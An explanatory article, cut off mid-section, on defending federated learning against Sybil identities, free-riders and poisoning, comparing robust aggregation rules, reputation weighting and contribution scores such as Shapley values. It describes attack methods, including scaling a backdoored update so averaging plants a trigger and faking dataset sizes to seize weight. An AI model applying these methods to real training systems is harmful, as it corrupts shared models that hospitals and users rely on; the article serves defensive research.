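# Weighting model updates by past contribution in federated learning: Sybil attacks, incentives and robustness

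## Federated learning with participants nobody can vouch for

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with whoever holds it. Phones can improve a shared keyboard model without uploading what their owners type, and hospitals can train a shared diagnostic model without exchanging patient records. Each participant trains on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. The name and the standard algorithm come from Google. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) reported that the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than conventional distributed training.

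The server operator never sees the participants' data and, in an open system, may not know who the participants are. The operator still has to decide how much weight to give each participant's model updates. One proposal is to give more weight to participants whose earlier updates improved the model.

### One round, and the weights in it

Training goes in rounds, and each round has the same steps:

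1. The server picks a random subset of participants and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers $w_t$.
2. Each chosen participant $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually passing over them several times in small batches.
3. The participant sends back its trained model $w_{t+1}^k$, or the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, which carries the same information. This difference is the participant's *update*. When it sums several local training steps, researchers also call it a pseudo-gradient.
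4. The server averages what it has received, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

The average in the last step is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by the participants in the average, and the fraction $n_k/n$ is participant $k$'s *aggregation weight*. A hospital with 900 patients and a clinic with 100 get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The average weights participants by size so that every example counts equally. If each participant takes a single step on all its data, the weighted average is exactly the step that one computer would take on the pooled data.

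However, $n_k$ is whatever the participant declares. The averaging routine in the open-source framework Flower, *FedAvg*, takes its weights by default from a field called "num-examples" in the participants' replies. NVIDIA's framework instead uses the number of local training steps. According to NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.workflows.base_fedavg* (2023), this number also comes from metadata attached to each result, and the weight is 1 if the field is missing. Neither routine's averaging step checks the figure, and it is hard to see how it could, since the method is meant to keep the data hidden.

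In *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) tested what happens when an attacker lies about how much data it has. In one test, 100 participants shared 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and a single attacker declared 10 million, which gave it more than 99 per cent of the weight. Accuracy fell quickly, even when they replaced the average with a weighted median or a trimmed mean, which are meant to withstand outliers. Ignoring declared sizes prevents this attack but lowers accuracy when honest participants hold different amounts of data. As a compromise, they have the server cap declared sizes at a maximum chosen so that, for example, the largest tenth of participants can never hold more than half the weight. This worked well in their experiments, but it assumes that attackers make up no more than a tenth of the participants.

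A smaller lie about dataset size can also do damage. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave honest participants 2,500 images each and attackers only 100, but let the attackers claim 2,500 as well, so the declared sizes looked normal. With eight attackers among twenty participants, accuracy dropped by 20 per cent under two defences that discard outlying updates. Some of that loss came from missing data, but attackers who mislabelled their images, and so also added nothing useful, reduced accuracy by only 2 to 5 per cent under the same defences.

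Weighting by dataset size can cause problems even when participants report their sizes truthfully. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) studied real splits of medical data. In one split, a single centre holds 53.4 per cent of the training images, so it alone determines the result under a size-weighted median, without any attack.

### What a dishonest participant might want

A *Byzantine* participant is one that may send anything, through fault or malice. The term covers participants with different aims, and a defence against one aim may not work against another.

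An attacker may only want to make the shared model perform badly. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) describes an attack in which the attacker picks a model with low accuracy and has fake participants send scaled-up updates that point from the current model towards the inaccurate one. This requires no training data and no knowledge of anyone else's updates, but the resulting drop in the shared model's performance is visible.

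A backdoor leaves no such trace, because the attacker wants a model that performs well in general and misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels purple cars as birds. The method exploits the server's averaging of updates. Suppose ten participants have equal weight. The attacker trains a backdoored copy of the model, takes its difference from the current one, and multiplies that difference by ten. The server divides by ten, so the new shared model lands close to the attacker's copy, especially late in training, when honest updates are small. A single attacker, chosen for one round, brought the model to 100 per cent accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled 8 of them reached 50 per cent backdoor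 accuracy, while one who could only poison training data needed to control 400.

Some participants have nothing against the model but want a reward without doing the work. The reward may be money or the finished model, which can be valuable where data is scarce. Lin, Du and Liu (2019) were the first to study these free-riders, in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*. They suggest that free-riders may lack suitable data, not want to use the data they have, or want to save computation. The crudest free-rider returns random numbers. A better one sends the difference between the last two shared models, which is essentially everyone's average update from the previous round. Since the model changes little between rounds, this recycled update looks plausible and will probably also pass a test on held-out data.

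Free-riding may do little harm to the model. In *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) analysed participants who return the model they received unchanged. If such participants account for half the declared data, each round moves the model half as far as it otherwise would. Given enough rounds, the expected result is still the model that the honest participants would have produced on their own, though the random variation around it grows with the amount of data the free-riders declare. Free-riding might therefore not concern an operator who cares only about the model, but it is a problem for one who pays for contributions.

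### Honest updates differ too

A natural defence is to look for updates that don't resemble the rest. This would work rather well if all participants drew their data from the same source, making it independent and identically distributed (IID), because honest updates would then cluster together. Federated data is usually non-IID. McMahan and colleagues counted this among the defining features of federated learning, because the data on one person's phone reflects that person's habits and won't represent the population. An honest update can therefore be an outlier just because its sender is unusual.

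Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, use a toy case to show how a robust aggregation rule can ignore honest participants. Suppose 101 honest participants each hold one number, 51 of them −1 and 50 of them +1. The true mean is about −0.01, but the median, like any other rule that picks the most typical participant, gives −1, which does not reflect the nearly half who hold +1. They found the same problem when they trained a digit recogniser with twenty honest participants and some digits much rarer than others. Taking the median of each parameter gave 97.7 per cent accuracy on IID data and 80.4 per cent when the participants' data differed, while plain averaging stayed near 98.8 per cent in both cases.

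In Malkani's hospital data, median-type rules most heavily discounted the participant that sent the most atypical updates. In the heart-disease dataset, this was the Swiss hospital, which holds 6 per cent of the records. In the other two datasets, larger institutions were discounted most. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) likewise reports that anomaly-detection defences mistake legitimate updates for malicious ones when data is non-IID.

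Attackers can hide in this variety. Karimireddy and colleagues had 5 of 25 participants copy the updates of one honest participant, exactly, round after round. A copy of an honest update can't be told from an honest update by its content. The copying nonetheless gives one participant's data six votes, and under the median it pulled accuracy on non-IID data down to 64.3 per cent, against 92.7 per cent for plain averaging. (One rule, which limits how far any single update can pull the model, held at 91.5 per cent.)

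### One party, many names

Five copies of an honest participant can come from five extra participants or from one party with five accounts. The general problem is older than federated learning. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* named it in 2002, in a study of peer-to-peer networks that guard against bad machines by giving the same task to several machines. This safeguard fails if those machines are really one machine using several names, each of which is called a *Sybil*.

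Douceur separates *entities*, the actual parties, from *identities*, the names they present. Without a trusted authority to tie one to the other, he argues, a party can practically always present more than one identity. The only direct way for two strangers to show that they are two is to do something that one of them could not do alone. So the network may demand a costly task, such as solving a computational puzzle, from each identity. Douceur proves that this helps less than one would hope:

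- A party with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass the test as ten identities.
- Unless the network tests all identities at the same moment, one party can pass any number of times, because it reuses the same computer for each test.
- Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones makes matters worse. If a newcomer needs $q$ vouchers, an attacker who has got $q$ identities accepted can admit as many more as it likes.

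If each faulty party can hold $g$ identities, a system that tolerates a fraction $\varphi$ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction $\varphi/g$ of faulty parties. For example, if each faulty party has ten identities, a network that survives when a third of its identities are faulty can survive only one faulty party in thirty. Douceur lists conditions under which resource tests would suffice, chiefly that everyone has nearly equal resources and that all tests happen at once, but he judges these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

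Requiring every identity in a round to return a trained update by the deadline does not reliably test whether each one has its own computing resources. Lin and colleagues' free-riders return an update without training anything, and a party that does train can submit the same work under several names. Extra identities are also easy to create. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) points out that an attacker can run fake participants in Android emulators and fully control them, which is much easier than breaking into real phones.

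If an attacker with $m$ identities joins ten honest participants and every identity has the same weight, the attacker's share of the average is $m/(10+m)$.

| Attacker's identities | Identities in total | Attacker's share | Share of each honest participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 20 | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 30 | 66.7% | 3.3% |

Under plain averaging, the attacker's share hardly limits their influence, because they can always scale up an update. The share matters once the server bounds the size of updates or takes a median, because these protections need an honest majority, and the attacker's ten identities are enough to remove it. Weighting by declared dataset size gives no protection either. If the ten honest participants hold 1,000 examples each, a single identity that declares 10,000 also gets half the weight. The cap that Portnoy and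 colleagues propose would protect against this false declaration but not against the ten accounts, because it only works if the number of attackers is limited.

Sybils can also succeed with a small share of the total weight. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) gave each of ten honest participants a single digit to learn from and added two Sybils that labelled ones as sevens. The Sybils made the final model misread 96.2 per cent of ones as sevens. They held only a sixth of the total weight, but they outnumbered the one honest participant who had examples of ones by two to one.

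### Letting weight be earned

Some federations can check who is who. Hospitals hold licences, and an authority can certify them. An open project that takes volunteers from anywhere has no such authority, and for it the idea of earned weight is attractive. The server gives each update a *contribution score*, an estimate of how much it helped the model. It keeps a running summary of those scores for each identity, its *reputation* $r_k$, and in the simplest version uses that in place of the declared size:

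$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_k r_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Suppose the ten honest participants in the earlier example have each built up a reputation of 1, while each of the attacker's twenty new identities starts at 0.05. The twenty Sybils together then weigh as much as one honest participant, and their share of the total weight falls from 66.7 to 9.1 per cent. Reputation scores may also discourage free-riders. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that participants who send nothing useful risk detection or a lower weight. Shi and colleagues also recommend considering past behaviour when setting participants' pay.

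The scheme has drawbacks even when nobody attacks it. In the original design of McMahan and colleagues, the server did not need to know where an update came from, so participants could have sent theirs through an anonymising network. A server that keeps records has to link each update to a lasting identity. If it scores updates individually, it must also see them individually, which is incompatible with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only their sum. The low starting weight also applies to honest newcomers as well as Sybils. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, criticise schemes that score behaviour for this, and add that a patient adversary can accumulate reputation before attacking.

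Whether earned weight is worth that drawback depends on three questions. The first is whether a participant can fake the score. The server has to estimate an update's usefulness without seeing the data behind it, and a recycled update can look useful. The second is whether a participant can abuse a good record. The formula lets the twenty Sybils behave well until each has a reputation of 1, at which point their share is back at 66.7 per cent. The third is whether a participant gains by registering several identities, which depends on details that look harmless. For instance, if the weight of any one identity is capped, an honest participant with twice the permitted amount of data gets full credit only by registering twice.

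## Aggregation rules that keep no reputation

Reputation changes the weights in an average, but an average is fragile whatever its weights are. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove this in a few lines in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Suppose the server adds up the updates of $n$ participants with fixed non-zero weights, $\sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i$, and the last participant wants the total to equal some vector $U$. If it knows the other updates, it sends

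$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i \Delta_i\Big)$$

and the total is exactly $U$. A smaller weight only means that the attacker has to send a larger vector. In an unprotected average, a newcomer with a weight of 0.001 can therefore do as much damage as an established participant with a weight of 0.1, and a scheme of earned weight needs some other limit on what a single update can do. Robust aggregation rules provide one. Most of them use only the current round's updates, which also makes them the obvious alternative to reputation.

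### Four rules and seven updates

In a toy model with two parameters, each update is a pair of numbers. Five honest participants send (5, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3), (3, 4) and (3, −4), which all have length 5 and average to (3.8, 0). Two Sybils both send (−40, 30). The plain average of all seven updates is (−8.7, 8.6), which moves the first parameter the wrong way.

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The *trimmed mean* drops a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end, with $\beta$ below one half, and averages the rest:

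$$\text{median}_j = \mathrm{med}\{\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{n,j}\}, \qquad \text{trimmed mean}_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{i \in U_j}\Delta_{i,j}$$

Here $j$ is a parameter and $U_j$ is the set of participants whose values remain after trimming. In the example, the first numbers in order are −40, −40, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, so their median is 3. The second numbers also have a median of 3, so the median rule gives (3, 3). Dropping two values at each end leaves 3, 3 and 4 for the first parameter and 0, 3 and 4 for the second, so the trimmed mean is (3.3, 2.3). Both rules get the first parameter roughly right, but the Sybils still push the second one up.

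Some error of this kind is unavoidable. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, show that if each of $n$ participants holds $s$ examples and a share $\alpha$ of participants is hostile, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

Recruiting more participants shrinks only the second term. When the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), the trimmed mean reaches this limit, and so does the median if each participant holds at least about as many examples as there are participants. Both results assume IID data.

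*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, selects one whole update. The operator chooses a number $f$ of attackers to withstand, and the server gives each update the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The lowest score wins. With seven participants and $f = 2$, each update has three neighbours. The squared distances from (5, 0) to its three are 10, 10 and 20, a score of 40. The other honest updates score 48 or 72 and each Sybil scores 5,190, so Krum returns (5, 0).

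Krum counts only near neighbours because attackers can collude. If the server chose the update closest to all the others, one attacker could send a vector extreme enough to drag the group's centre away, and an accomplice could send a vector at the new centre and be chosen. Krum's condition $n > 2f+2$ ensures that every update has at least one honest update among its neighbours. Its proof also requires honest updates to be IID and not very noisy. With seven participants and two attackers, the typical noise must be below about a seventh of the true gradient's length. The honest updates in the example vary much more than that, so the proof does not cover Krum's good choice there.

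*Norm clipping* keeps everyone but shortens any update longer than a limit $M$ before averaging:

$$\mathrm{clip}_M(\Delta_i) = \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1, \|\Delta_i\|/M)}$$

With $M = 5$, each Sybil's update shrinks to (−4, 3) and the average is (1.6, 0.9), which points roughly the right way but is much too short. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping against an attacker who wanted certain people's handwritten sevens read as ones. With one attacker among the 30 participants in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor and barely affected the main task, while a limit of 5 on its own did not stop it. The limit applies to each identity, so two Sybils in the same round could each send half of an update of length 5, and both halves would be under the limit of 3.

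### Why the honest must be a majority

Suppose five honest participants send vectors near (4, 0) and five Sybils send vectors near (−4, 0). If the two groups swapped vectors, the server would receive the same ten vectors. Any rule that uses only the vectors must therefore return the same answer in both cases, and that answer is badly wrong in at least one of them. The attackers can make the error as large as they like by sending vectors further from the honest ones.

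Below one half, the damage has a limit, but it grows quickly as attackers approach that share. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by its robustness coefficient $\kappa^*$. This is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates, in the worst case. They show that every robust rule has

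$$\kappa^* \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

With 100 participants, this minimum is 0.125 for 10 attackers, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49. A similar factor appears in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025), which studies how much a trained model can change when one training example changes. In the worst case it considers, attackers who make up at least a third of the participants can cancel out one honest subgroup entirely and outweigh another.

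Bareilles and colleagues also give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. This variant averages the updates with the best Krum scores, and practitioners had preferred it for years. By their formulas, with 10 attackers among 100 participants, the coefficient is between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it keeps 90 updates. Krum does poorly partly because it discards 99 updates when only 10 come from attackers.

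These rules are not safe in practice even when well over half the clients are honest, because an attacker who knows the rule can search for the updates that push its output furthest in the wrong direction. *FoggyTrust* (2026) still describes Krum, the trimmed mean and the median as vulnerable to such attacks.

An attacker can easily break the majority condition by adding Sybils. With ten honest participants, the median tolerates nine Sybils and Krum, which has a stricter condition, tolerates seven, but an attacker who can register nine accounts can usually register a tenth. A modified Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) also reaches the limit of one half. The operator also has to choose $f$, or how much to trim, in advance, with little to base the choice on in an open system. Tertulino and colleagues found that all three robust rules they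 tested failed once half the participants were Sybils trained on real patient records with flipped labels.

A weighted median resists attack only if honest participants hold a majority of the weight. In Malkani's tests, one medical centre held more than half of the training images. When that centre attacked, rules that weighted updates by data share lost 16 to 25 percentage points of accuracy to the attack. Unweighted robust rules lost only 2 to 4 points to the attack, plus 8 to 10 because the centre's honest data was missing. A median weighted by reputation would also be vulnerable if attackers held most of the reputation.

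### What trusted data buys

A server can break the symmetry between two equal groups if it has some reliable data of its own. *Zeno*, a rule by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), tries out each update on a few examples and scores the result:

$$s(i) = L(w) - L(w + \Delta_i) - \rho\,\|\Delta_i\|^2$$

$L$ is the loss on the server's examples, so the first two terms measure how much the update improves the model on them. The last term penalises large updates, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The server discards the $b$ lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. It draws its examples only after the updates arrive, so attackers can't tailor their updates to those examples.

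Suppose that in the toy model the loss falls by 1 for each unit added to the first parameter and does not depend on the second. With $\rho = 0.01$, the honest updates score between 2.75 and 4.75 and the Sybil updates score −65. If $b = 2$, Zeno returns (3.8, 0), the honest average. In principle Zeno needs only one honest participant, but $b$ must be at least the number of attackers, and setting $b$ too high discards honest updates.

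*FLTrust*, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) introduced, doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers. In each round the server trains on its own small dataset and gets an update $\Delta_0$. It gives each participant a trust score $T_i$ based on how closely the participant's update points in the same direction, and rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$:

$$T_i = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

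If the server's own update is (5, 0), the honest participants get trust scores of 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The Sybils' updates point the wrong way and get 0, so the result is (3.9, 0).

The difference between the two kinds of rule appears when the attacker increases its Sybils from two to six and the number of honest participants stays at five. In the last column, Krum allows for four attackers (the most its condition permits), the trimmed mean drops four values at each end, and Zeno discards six updates.

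| Rule | Two Sybils | Six Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−8.7, 8.6) | (−20.1, 16.4) |
| Median | (3, 3) | (−40, 30) |
| Trimmed mean | (3.3, 2.3) | (−25.7, 21.3) |
| Krum | (5, 0) | (−40, 30) |
| Norm clipping | (1.6, 0.9) | (−0.5, 1.6) |
| Zeno | (3.8, 0) | (3.8, 0) |
| FLTrust | (3.9, 0) | (3.9, 0) |

Krum fails completely because each Sybil now has five identical neighbours and so gets a score of 0, the best possible. Zeno would also fail if the operator had left $b$ at 2, because it would keep four Sybils and return (−15.7, 13.3).

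Adding identities still increases an attacker's influence under FLTrust. If all six Sybils copy the honest update (3, 4), each gets a trust score of 0.6 and the result becomes (3.5, 1.9). With enough copies, it approaches (3, 4). The Sybils can't reverse the server's direction, since only updates that point partly the same way have any weight, but they can pull the model sideways. FLTrust can also exclude honest participants. An honest update of (0, 5), from someone with very unusual data, would get a trust score of 0.

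In Cao and colleagues' experiments, 100 trusted examples were usually enough. FLTrust tolerated up to 90 per cent hostile participants in one test on handwritten digits. Across six datasets, it withstood an attack designed against it when 40 to 60 per cent of participants were hostile. Most of the model's quality still came from the participants. When the server trained on its 100 digits alone, the model misclassified 21 per cent of test images, compared with 5 per cent under FLTrust.

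These results depend on the trusted data resembling the clients' data. When 60 per cent of the server's examples showed the same digit, the tailored attack produced a 13 per cent error rate. At 80 per cent, the error rate was 90 per cent, no better than guessing. FLTrust may also fail if someone poisons the trusted data. Cao and colleagues think a company can prevent this cheaply by having its employees produce and label a small dataset. They cite Google, which had employees type on its keyboard app to create one.

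That may work for keyboards, but it is harder for hospitals. Tertulino and colleagues point out that the server would need representative clinical data, which federated learning was supposed to make unnecessary. Zeno has the same problem, because its guarantee for participants with different data assumes that the server's examples represent the whole dataset. Xie and colleagues give the example of volunteer computing, where the server already holds all the data and hands out pieces of it to volunteers.

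### Small biases over many rounds

Without trusted data, a rule can limit the damage in each round and still let the model drift. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) explains this with attacks that hide in the noise of honest training. Each honest participant estimates its gradient from a small random batch of examples, so its values vary randomly. Suppose the correct gradient value for one parameter is 1 and honest values vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. An attacker who always sends −9 is only one standard deviation below the mean, where many honest values also fall, so no test on a single round can reliably detect the attack. Over many rounds, the honest errors cancel out, but the attacker's error keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

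Karimireddy and colleagues turn this into a theorem about any method whose result stays the same when the senders' names are shuffled within each round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all of this type. For each such method they construct a simple, strongly convex problem on which the expected error never falls below the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\delta$ is the hostile share, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest gradients and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Neither more rounds nor an honest majority helps. If the server can't track senders between rounds, it has only one pool of values, which looks just like honest noise around a slightly different answer.

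Their repair is *momentum*. Each participant keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that average in place of the latest gradient:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\,m_{i,t-1}$$

(This $\beta$ is unrelated to the trimming fraction.) With $\beta = 0.99$, the average covers roughly the last hundred gradients and cuts the honest variance at least a hundredfold. In the example, the honest standard deviation falls from 10 to 1 or less. An attacker who keeps sending −9 is now at least ten standard deviations from the honest mean, so a robust rule can deal with it. To stay hidden, the attacker has to send a value much closer to the honest mean, which does much less harm.

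The server then needs a suitable robust rule to combine the averages. Karimireddy and colleagues propose *centred clipping*, which limits how far each participant can pull the result away from a reference point $v$, normally the previous round's result:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\Big)$$

If the previous result was (4, 0) and the limit $\tau$ is 5, the seven original updates give (2.7, 0.8). This is closer to the honest average than the result of ordinary norm clipping, because the server measures distance from the previous result, which is a sensible guess, rather than from zero.

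For momentum combined with a rule that meets their definition of robustness, they prove that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\Big)}$$

over $T$ rounds, so the damage fades as training continues. The proof for centred clipping only covers a hostile share of up to 10 per cent, and its constants are very large. The analysis also assumes that everyone draws from the same data. Later, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, found weaknesses in centred clipping and designed an attack that gets around it and sharply lowers accuracy on image classification.

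The general conclusion that a robust aggregation rule is not enough by itself has held up better than the particular rule. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) still accepts this conclusion and adds a method for reducing the variance of honest updates.

### When the server samples participants

Much of the recent work deals with the assumption that every participant takes part in every round, which is rarely true in federated learning. If 30 per cent of a large population is hostile and the server picks ten participants at random each round, any given round has about a 5 per cent chance of a hostile majority. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is more than 99 per cent. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that in those rounds no robust rule can reliably separate hostile from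 honest updates if it uses only that round's updates, and that simply adding momentum does not solve the problem.

The choice of rule also matters more when only some participants are sampled at each step. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) sampled half of them in digit-recognition tests and found that its method worked with every robust rule tested except the median, which collapsed under two of the attacks.

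These rules become less reliable when participants drop in and out. According to *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026), the hostile share varies most when few participants are online, and attackers can choose to join just those rounds. Such rounds may also have too few participants for a rule such as Krum to work. Waiting to update the model until enough participants are present removes the spikes in the hostile share but slows training. The paper instead proposes storing updates across rounds until there are enough. Neither remedy lets the server check whether updates come from different parties, so an attacker whose Sybils are always online could still supply the required number.

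### Momentum is not reputation

With momentum, each participant averages its own updates over time. The server still gives every identity the same weight, $1/n$, and keeps no record of who has been helpful.

By contrast, *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive weighting scheme that uses participants' past behaviour. In each round, the server compares the direction of a participant's update with that of the combined update. It averages the results over all past rounds and turns the average into a score for the participant. After 99 rounds of good behaviour, one bad round moves the average only a hundredth of the way towards that round's result, so a good record protects a participant who starts to misbehave.

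With momentum, a participant who has been honest for a thousand rounds has no more influence than one who joined recently, so an attacker gains no extra influence by behaving honestly first, as in a build-up attack. But fifty new Sybils also each get full weight immediately. A reputation system that gives newcomers low weight would at least make them wait for full influence.

Both approaches need identities that persist across rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the same participants are hostile throughout training. Their lower bound applies to every method, including those with memory, if the hostile identities can change from round to round. They acknowledge that Sybils could cause this problem and suggest registering all participants beforehand, perhaps with some form of identification.

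## Scoring a contribution, and faking the score

A reputation scheme must first give each update a contribution score. Different ways of calculating this score can give very different answers about who contributed most. They also differ in what the server has to hold and in how easily a participant can get a good score without good data.

### Testing updates on held-out data

The simplest score is the fall in loss on held-out examples when the server applies only participant $i$'s update, $L(w) - L(w + \Delta_i)$. This is Zeno's score without the penalty for large updates. Gauntlet, a system for training language models with participants from the open internet, uses a loss score of this kind. With $n$ participants, the server must test $n+1$ models each round, the current one and one for each update.

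This score ignores overlap. Two hospitals with nearly identical patients both get full credit, although the second adds little once the model has learned from the first. *Leave-one-out* instead measures what the whole group would lose without participant $i$:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

$N$ is the set of participants, and $v(S)$ is the value of the model built from the updates of a group $S$, such as its accuracy on the held-out data. Leave-one-out also needs $n+1$ tests, but it overcorrects for overlap between participants. If either of two hospitals could leave without much loss, both score close to zero, even if the model would be useless if both left.

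The *Shapley value*, which dates from 1953 and comes from game theory, avoids both problems by averaging over every order in which the participants could have joined. In each order, a participant gets credit for the increase in value at the moment it joins. If $S$ is the group that joined before $i$, the average is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S + i) - v(S)\big]$$

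The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$, and $S + i$ is the group after $i$ joins.

*GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three people and a project worth 100 points. Alone, A and B would each produce 50 points and C 10. A and B together would produce 60, while either of them with C would produce 90. So A and B mostly duplicate each other's work, while C produces little alone but complements both.

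| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **35** | **35** | **30** |

With the same figures, testing each person alone gives scores of 50, 50 and 10, while leave-one-out gives 10, 10 and 40. If the three split a payment in proportion to their scores, C would get 9 per cent under the first method, 67 per cent under leave-one-out and 30 per cent under the Shapley value.

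The Shapley value is the only score that meets these four conditions: the scores add up to the value of the whole group, a participant that never adds anything gets zero, two participants that add the same to every group get the same score, and scores from separate tasks can be added together. These conditions don't cover false identities, and a participant can increase its total by submitting the same data under several names.

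The main practical problem is cost. An exact calculation needs a model for every possible group, which means 1,024 models for ten participants and over a million for twenty. Strictly speaking, the participants would have to train each of these models from scratch. Liu and colleagues avoid the retraining by having the server store the round's updates and build the model for any group $S$ from them:

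$$w_S = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,\Delta_i$$

Here $n_S$ is the number of examples the group holds. Participants declare these sizes themselves, so a false declaration distorts the scores as well as the average. The formula seems to be a good substitute for retraining. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, compared the two with nine participants on four image datasets and found rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means the same ranking. Leave-one-out scores had a correlation of only 0.48 to 0.75 with the retrained values.

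Testing all those models still takes a long time. In a trial with ten participants, it accounted for about 98.5 per cent of the running time. GTG-Shapley, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, saves time in three ways:

- If the combined model is hardly better or worse than the one before it, the server skips the round and gives everyone zero.
- The server samples orders of joining, and stops partway through an order once the group so far performs about as well as the full group.
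- Early joiners get most of the credit in any order, so the server rotates the participants through the first few positions to give each the same number of early turns.

In tests on handwritten digits, GTG-Shapley's estimates were within 0.01 of the Shapley values computed by retraining in every setting but one of the five, where participants held mostly different digits. When participants had similar data, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times faster than the next fastest method.

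### Scores under secure aggregation

Under secure aggregation, the server can't calculate any of these scores, because it sees only the model before and after the round. A participant can calculate its own leave-one-out score by subtracting its update from the combined model, but Jaramillo Velez and colleagues point out that the server then has to accept the reported score without being able to check it.

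They propose a score called Everybody-Else, which uses only what the other participants report. Each participant $j$ reports how much better the full group does than $j$ alone, and how much the group without $j$ improves on the starting model. If $r_j$ is the average of these two numbers and $R$ is the sum over all participants, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{EE}_i = \frac{R - r_i}{(n-1)\,R}\; v(N)$$

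With nine participants, the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 with Shapley values calculated from each round's updates, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out. However, the Everybody-Else score gives credit to participants who contribute nothing. In one example, three participants contribute 0, 1 and 2 to a total of 3, and their scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues describe the score as resistant to direct manipulation, but acknowledge that a participant can lower others' scores by reporting too low a number. Because the scores always add up to the same total, this also raises the participant's own score. If the useless participant in their example reports 0 instead of the true 3, its score doubles to 1.5, the highest of the three. They suggest countering this with outlier detection or a median of the reports. Either would need most reports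 to be honest, and their analysis assumes no Sybils and no collusion.

### Comparing updates with the average

Other schemes do without held-out data. They score an update by the cosine of the angle between it and the combined update $\Delta$:

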